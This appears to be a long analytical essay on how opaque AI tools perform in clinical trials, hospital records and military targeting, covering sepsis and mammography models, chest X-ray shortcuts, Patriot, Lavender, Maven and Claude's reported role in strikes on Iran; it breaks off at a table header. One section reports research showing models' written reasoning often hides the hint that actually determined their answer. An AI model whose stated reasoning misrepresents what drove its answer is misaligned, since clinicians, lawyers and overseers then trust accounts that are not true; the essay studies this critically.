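A vignette experiment can compare groups fairly because everyone sees the same cases, but the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, which varies in a hospital. In the 2023 experiment, biased models supplied the predictions for half of the AI-assisted cases. If only one prediction in fifty is wrong, as might happen with a good tool, clinicians have less reason to stay alert and may miss a larger share of the errors. Over months of use, though, they may learn how the model tends to err, which nobody could do in six cases.

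Whether a tool helps overall also depends on how many of its predictions are biased. If the averages from that experiment are accurate, a tool without heat maps would raise accuracy as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased, because 0.8 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.2 × 11.3. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. Both limits are rough because the intervals around the averages are wide. An overall gain could also hide harm to one group. If the tool is biased only for patients over 80, all of the harm falls on them while other patients benefit.

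Vignettes also leave out much of what protects patients. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague, or reverse a treatment that isn't working. But she is also tired, has other patients, and will have to defend herself if she overrules the machine and is wrong. These influences work in opposite directions, and an experiment that omits them cannot show which is stronger.

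Some researchers try to imitate practice more closely. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors interview a simulated patient by voice, and the researchers measure, among other outcomes, how often the doctors submit a diagnosis that matches a wrong suggestion from the AI. However, the patient is a language model, the cases are deliberately difficult, and no such experiment measures whether real patients recover.

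The gap between experiments and practice is wider for military operations. In an experiment, misidentifying a target kills nobody, and no enemy is trying to deceive the algorithm. Participants also know they are in an experiment, so they may expect a trick. The military record includes what crews did when real systems gave them wrong information.

### Language models that state their reasoning

A large language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, without a surrogate or a heat map. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates its answer partly from this text, so the text can influence the answer, much as the selected words did in the 2016 method. But the model also uses the rest of the prompt, and something missing from the written reasoning may have determined the answer.

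In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In most of these cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that prompted it. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

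A referral letter can act as such a hint. Suppose a family doctor writes that she suspects a blood clot in the lung, and the hospital gives her letter to a language model along with the test results. The model suggests a clot and cites the patient's heart rate and oxygen level as evidence. The hospital doctor takes the answer as independent confirmation, although the model may only have repeated the family doctor's suspicion.

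In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added two numbers. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

The researchers also gave the model a medical case, a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. Inside the network, the researchers found activity that corresponded to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that fits all of these signs, although the model had not named it. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness. A doctor would endorse the model's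 unstated step through pre-eclampsia. The method requires access to the network's internal activity and much expert labour, so it is suited to developers rather than hospital staff.

A doctor can still check a model's written argument against the patient's record, and a sound argument is useful whatever its source. But she should not assume that it describes how the model reached its answer. In the case of the suspected clot, she can delete the family doctor's suspicion from the letter and ask the model again. If it no longer suggests a clot, its first answer depended on that suspicion and was not an independent second opinion.

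## Clinical trials and hospital records of black-box tools

A hospital can test a model on patients even if it cannot follow the model's calculation, and London's defence of black boxes depends on such tests. The best trials so far give hospitals good reason to use an opaque tool for a narrow task in conditions like those of the trial. In the best-known failures, developers had tested their models only on data much like the data used to build them. Tests on other hospitals' patients exposed most of these failures, in one case after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model.

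### Diagnosing eye disease without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Doctors can treat the condition if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic and gives a result that no specialist reviews.

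Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The system reported whether it detected more than mild disease, or prompted staff to take better pictures. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and scanned the thickness of the retina. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the system's results, and the researchers treated their grades as the correct answers. The system's maker paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the maker access to it until the data were final.

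Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. It also flagged 65 of the other 621. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The formal test required less than these targets, only that the results rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%. In three earlier studies, however, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The FDA authorised IDx-DR as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician's review.

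An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the trial's stricter reference standard, novice photographers, and less selected group of patients. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected to miss 3 cases in 100, but the trial's figure implies about 13. The researchers could measure the drop without knowing how the software reached its answers.

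IDx-DR is not completely opaque, however. Separate detectors identify the signs that eye doctors use, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Specialists therefore know what each detector is for, although most are deep networks. This helped the researchers interpret the lower specificity in people under 65, which probably occurred because younger retinas reflect light in a way that can look like fatty deposits.

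The trial measured agreement with expert graders, not how many people kept their sight. For retinopathy, this is a reasonable substitute because other research has shown that finding it early helps, but the measure covers only that disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. An eye doctor might have noticed the other six, but nobody had built or tested the system to look for this sign.

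### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is stronger evidence because researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without the tool, then waited to see which cancers the screening had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026).

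Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, a deep network called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, which helped fund the trial, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

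Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are a good test of an opaque tool because a missed cancer can be diagnosed later regardless of the software's score. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

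| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just inside the margin. The data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance.

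The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen just as much if the extra cancers had been harmless ones that would never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks most of them mattered, because they were typically small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, though these numbers are small. It is not yet known whether the AI prevents deaths.

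A hospital that screens a similar population can reasonably conclude from MASAI that this tool saves a great deal of work without making screening much worse, and that it probably makes screening better. It can conclude this even though nobody can explain how the network arrives at a score of 10. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested radiologists working with the software, not the software alone. MASAI also had no group in which radiologists used an interpretable tool such as AsymMirai, so it supports using an opaque tool over using no tool but does not show that the tool had to be opaque.

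### Language models that advise clinicians

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit from AI in mammography and colonoscopy, where software flags something in an image and researchers have run randomised trials. Language models are harder to test because clinicians can ask them about anything and their mistakes take many forms.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with comments on possible errors. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors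 and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These are relative reductions in errors that reviewers identified from written records. The tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make the improvement in care look larger than it was. The study found no statistically significant difference in how many patients said they felt better afterwards. OpenAI took part in the research. The clinics put considerable effort into persuading staff to use the tool, and the researchers say the results required that effort. This supports Hatherley and colleagues' point that an accurate output helps only if clinicians act on it.

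*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that used written cases instead of patients. In the trial, 92 doctors worked through five cases based on real ones, with or without access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 6.5 percentage points higher on how they would manage the patient (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

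The American trial used random assignment but included no patients, and the Nairobi study, which did include them, had only weak measures of their health. Together they make it likely that a language model can help clinicians avoid some errors. However, they are much weaker evidence for relying on one than MASAI is for relying on mammography software. Newer models have also replaced both models tested.

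### Shortcuts in X-rays

Testing a model on held-out patients from its own hospital cannot expose a shortcut that works there. Rudin's example of a chest X-ray network that used the word "portable" comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used about 158,000 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two places but only 0.82 on images from Indiana.

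The difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals' X-rays explains much of this. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the NIH, so a network could do well by recognising which hospital an image came from. The researchers found that a network could identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. They also calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, would reach an AUC of 0.86.

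Outside validation exposed the failure, and heat maps then helped to explain it by showing that the network drew on the corners of the images, where radiographers place metal markers that differ between hospitals. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports the same pattern. Networks that seemed excellent at detecting COVID-19 did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and the researchers traced part of the problem to text markers and patient positioning. In both cases the heat maps were useful to researchers who already knew that something was wrong and had time to look at many images, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had neither that knowledge nor that time.

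Researchers can sometimes detect a model's reliance on confounding variables without data from a second hospital. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The network could also identify which scanner had produced an image, and some scanners were used more for patients with suspected fractures. The researchers then built a test set that matched patients with and without fractures on factors such as age, scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray. On this set, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The test used records that were already available, but someone had to suspect that the scanner mattered before designing it.

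An interpretable model might have exposed the metal markers sooner. If a prototype network had stored a patch showing a marker in the corner, a radiologist reviewing the prototypes would have seen at once that it had nothing to do with pneumonia. Prototypes would probably have been less help in showing that the network relied on the scanner, which can leave faint traces of contrast and noise across the whole image. A radiologist looking at a patch of bone would see only bone, even if the network was responding to the noise in it.

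### A simple model that its maker kept secret

The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems failed in a different way. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's records software. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and quick treatment saves lives. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

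*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

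*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the timing of the predictions in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The study counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
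| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors suspected sepsis, the model was no better than chance. Some of the drop may reflect how little data exists early in a stay. But the model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so part of its apparent accuracy came from data showing that a doctor had already begun treatment. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

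The data used to build the model made this worse. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Epic had therefore trained the model to detect sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study's conclusions. Singh thought Epic had made no calculation errors but had used a definition of sepsis that did not matter to hospitals or patients.

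The model was a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. Caruana's colleagues chose the same kind of model for pneumonia in the 1990s because doctors could read it. Epic's was a black box to outsiders because the company kept it proprietary. Fierce Healthcare quotes Epic as saying that customers could find accuracy figures and information about the model's training on a company website. But independent researchers could not examine the model before hospitals bought it.

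Publishing the weights would probably have exposed the antibiotic problem quickly. Any doctor who saw that antibiotic orders raised the score would have questioned using it to decide when to order antibiotics. But it took validation to find that the model missed two thirds of cases, and a description of the training data to find that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The weights would not have revealed either fault. The case is therefore good evidence against secrecy but only weak evidence against complex models.

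It also shows how slow outside validation can be. The Michigan patients were in hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, but the study appeared in June 2021. A hospital could have compared alerts with diagnoses after a few months and stopped using the model. Results elsewhere varied widely, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, which found that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

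### The replacement

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which is harder to interpret but works better. It is the same type of model as XGBoost, uses a newer international definition of sepsis, and can be trained on a hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set the alert threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

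| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than the new model's in every system. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, the new model's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The comparison shows that an opaque model can predict sepsis better than the simple one it replaces. It does not show that complexity caused the improvement, because Epic changed the type of model, the definition and the training at once. The researchers also did not measure whether patients fared better.

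The table also shows why a good result at one hospital is not enough. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The new model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. In all four systems, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Epic said that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

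A model already in use can affect the records used to test it. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient who did not need them, the alert may count as correct. Prince and colleagues describe the same kind of distortion that occurs when doctors withdraw treatment because of a prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely.

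A silent test, in which the model scores real patients as they arrive but nobody sees the scores, avoids the problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of the new Epic model on 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts hospital group. Under the sepsis definition the model was trained on, there were 5,832 cases and the AUC was 0.89. Under two other definitions in official use, the AUC was 0.94 with 2,366 cases and 0.85 with 3,881 cases.

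The figure of 0.89 also makes the model look better than it is. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and nearly all of them were easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. A hospital that wants to know whether the model will help on its wards should ask for the AUC among admitted patients.

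None of these studies measured whether patients survived more often. There is more evidence on survival for TREWS, a rival system. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study at five hospitals in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. According to Healthcare Dive, the study compared patients by whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster for patients with obvious symptoms, or on wards with more staff, and either could affect survival. Random assignment, as in MASAI, would rule out these explanations.

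### New cameras, versions and patients

A trial provides evidence of an average effect in particular hospitals over a particular period. MASAI's patients came from one country's screening programme. The retinopathy trial found no significant difference in accuracy by race, but only 12 of the 819 people analysed were Asian, too few to detect any but a very large difference. A clinic with mostly Asian patients would be relying on the plausible argument that retinal haemorrhages look the same in everyone, which is based on knowledge of the disease and of what the detectors look for, not on the trial.

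The retinopathy trial also used a single model of camera. When the system's maker wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new study at eight clinics in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina, so the old results could not be assumed to apply to it. They also can't be assumed to apply to a competitor's product. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three separate studies of another system, with more than 1,200 patients.

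Software can change before a trial finishes. MASAI enrolled its last patient in December 2022 and reported interval cancers more than three years later. The trial used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers the two were practically equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. These results are reassuring, but a comparison on past mammograms cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

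Monitoring after launch can fill some of these gaps, though fewer than hospitals might hope. Suppose a clinic screens 200 people a year for retinopathy and, as in the trial, about 48 of them have it. If the system's true sensitivity is 87%, the clinic could by chance measure anything from 78% to 96% in a single year, so it would struggle to notice a fall to 80%. To measure sensitivity at all, it would also have to send some patients with negative results to a specialist, because otherwise nobody would learn about the missed cases. Clinics can pool their results, but the average may hide a problem with one clinic's camera.

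Hospitals cannot run a new trial after every change to their equipment or software, so someone has to judge which changes matter. Test results alone are a poor basis for that judgment. An engineer who knows that IDx-DR looks for small haemorrhages can predict that a blurrier camera will cause trouble and that new record-keeping software will not. If the network gave only a score, she would have to test the effect of both changes.

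## The military record

The University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because it knew which of its patients had developed sepsis. An armed force rarely has comparable records of who or what it attacked. Outsiders learn about its black-box systems from accident inquiries, officials' public statements and anonymous insiders, and they never see most of the data.

An official inquiry is usually the best of these sources, because investigators can question the crew and examine the equipment. Next is a sworn statement, then a public statement by a named official, who has a reputation to lose. Anonymous officials may know more than those who speak openly, but readers cannot check what they were in a position to know. This ranking is rough, because armed forces often investigate themselves. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026)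 describes a US Army review of an attack that killed six American soldiers and did not involve AI. The review concluded that the army had made "every effort" to prevent deaths, but some soldiers' sworn statements in the same report described shortcomings in the site's security.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case is that of Patriot, an American air-defence system that did not use machine learning. Its computer classifies whatever its radar tracks, and can either recommend launching a missile or launch one itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April, killing the pilot. Between the two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

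In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's software compared each object's flight profile with stored criteria, and the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their system also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

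The inquiry found that the criteria were far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The crew had trained mainly on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

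People had written all of these rules, and an engineer with access to them could have followed the whole calculation. The crew saw only the result, so the system was a black box to them. Seeing the criteria probably wouldn't have helped them much, because they had a minute and believed a missile was about to hit them. But someone who compared the criteria with a list of Iraqi weapons before the war could have seen that the criteria were too broad.

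In the Hornet's case, US Central Command concluded that Patriot had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that they would not fire automatically. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching on 2 April, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness. The battery's computer was in automatic mode, so the battery fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire. Scharre's account relies partly on interviews and deserves somewhat less weight than the official finding. If it is right, the soldiers misunderstood what their order would do, which is a more basic kind of opacity than not knowing why the computer classified an aircraft as a missile.

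The armed forces could also point to successes. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The board said that operators had learned to trust the software and that the system worked largely automatically, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

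Patriot's misclassification of friendly aircraft was a form of distribution shift, although nobody had trained the system on data. Its designers had prepared for large numbers of missiles, but it was operating among large numbers of friendly aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, later wrote that tests had revealed the problem years earlier, but the army had neither corrected it nor trained crews to expect it.

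### Lavender

The evidence about Israel's Lavender system is much weaker. It comes mainly from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a machine-learning program that scored most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The program learned the characteristics of known members, such as frequent changes of phone, and looked for them in everybody else. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

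The officers said the army approved widespread use of the list after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% to be correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

The 90% figure is a positive predictive value, so it doesn't measure how many militants the program missed. If it held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. But no outsider has seen the sample, and the result depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One officer said the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the program then picked out police officers and civil defence workers. A checker who used the same broad definition would have counted them as correct. The figure also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured,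 because a lower threshold adds people the program rated as less likely to be militants.

The Israeli army told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk in which an officer who led AI work in Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from known ones. He said that people made the final decisions. His talk makes it hard to accept that the army had no such tools, but it does not confirm the 90% and 20-second figures or how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

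Later writers have stated the claims with more confidence than the evidence allows. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, gives Lavender a false-positive rate of 10–20% and lists it among documented cases of harm to which automation contributed. In the same list, he attributes the American strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 to automated analysis of movements, but the US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved. Mackiewicz blames the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz on the aircraft's targeting system. The American inquiry found equipment failures, but also that the system had at one point lined up with the correct building. The crew kept watching the hospital because it matched the description they had received.

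Even if analysts can see the evidence behind a score, they need time to review it. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional analyst who has three minutes to review a man whom a program has scored seven out of ten. The system shows her his social media posts, his contacts and his journeys past an enemy base. She can't read the language of the posts, and his contacts and journeys might only mean that he lives nearby. She skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. The story describes a system that shows its user plenty of reasons for a score and still gets little scrutiny, though it is not evidence about any real army.

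### Maven's measured accuracy

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display. It classifies possible targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. Military Times also gives a figure of roughly 60%, which it attributes to Defense Department data.

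These figures do not include a false-alarm rate, the number of images or a description of how the army chose them. A hospital would want equivalent information before buying a scanner. The figures also describe software from 2024 or earlier, and no newer comparison with human analysts seems to be public.

A less accurate system can still be useful if it examines more images. If an army has 1,000 images that contain tanks and an analyst has time to examine only 100, at 84% accuracy she would find the tanks in 84. Maven could examine all 1,000 and, at 60%, find the tanks in 600, or perhaps 300 in snow. Someone would then have to separate those from the false alarms, and how long that takes depends on the missing false-alarm rate. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people using Maven, had matched the output of a targeting cell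 that employed some 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The armed forces' main argument for Maven is this output, which does not measure how many mistakes the system makes.

One officer Manson interviewed said he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. That may be enough if Maven has already done the tedious part of the work, but the officer may instead have stopped checking, and it is impossible to tell which from his speed alone.

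Recognition failed in another American test, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021, according to Defense One. An experimental program had learned to find a single missile in images that one sensor took at an angle. When the air force gave it images of several missiles that another sensor had taken from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, yet it reported 90% confidence in its answers. An analyst who relied on that figure would have had no warning of the failure. Simpson had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure, so his account is fairly strong evidence, although the air force did not publish the data.

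There is similar evidence from Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

### Claude in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By then, Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The paper cites The Washington Post, but Military Times, citing the same newspaper, reports that the software generated hundreds of sets of coordinates, which helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. On the second account, many of the targets may have come from plans that people made before the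 war. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A commentary in the Deccan Herald describes Claude as an analytical engine, not an autonomous trigger. The armed forces give a similar account. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helped staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. No public source disputes that people held this formal authority.

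A drafted legal justification, like the written reasoning that Anthropic's researchers tested in 2025, may not describe why the model ranked a target where it did. A military lawyer who starts with a finished draft in favour of the strike also has to look for the objections herself.

No public source gives an error rate for Claude in this role. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading language models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models had to answer from memory, whereas Maven supplies Claude with intelligence reports, so the figures are little guide to its accuracy in targeting. Their argument about testing is stronger. The Pentagon wants to adopt new models within 30 days of their release, and in May it raised the number of companies that may supply them to its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it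 has not expanded its capacity to evaluate the models to keep pace.

False information from a language model also allegedly nearly caused a military incident. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which three senators cite a public report about an aborted operation in the Pacific. Special Operations Command Pacific had allegedly distributed intelligence that contained false information generated by AI. Two members of the House of Representatives wrote that the military had prepared to intercept a misidentified ship and could have started a war with China, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The members of Congress were asking for investigations and briefings, and their letters add no independent evidence to the original report.

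### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, while Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of the base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that by 2016 a wall separated the school from the base.

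The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to withhold it until after the elections. Officials also said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. The public therefore knows of its findings only through officials who described them to journalists. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays some of what they told Bloomberg.

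| Claim | Who made it | Reported by |
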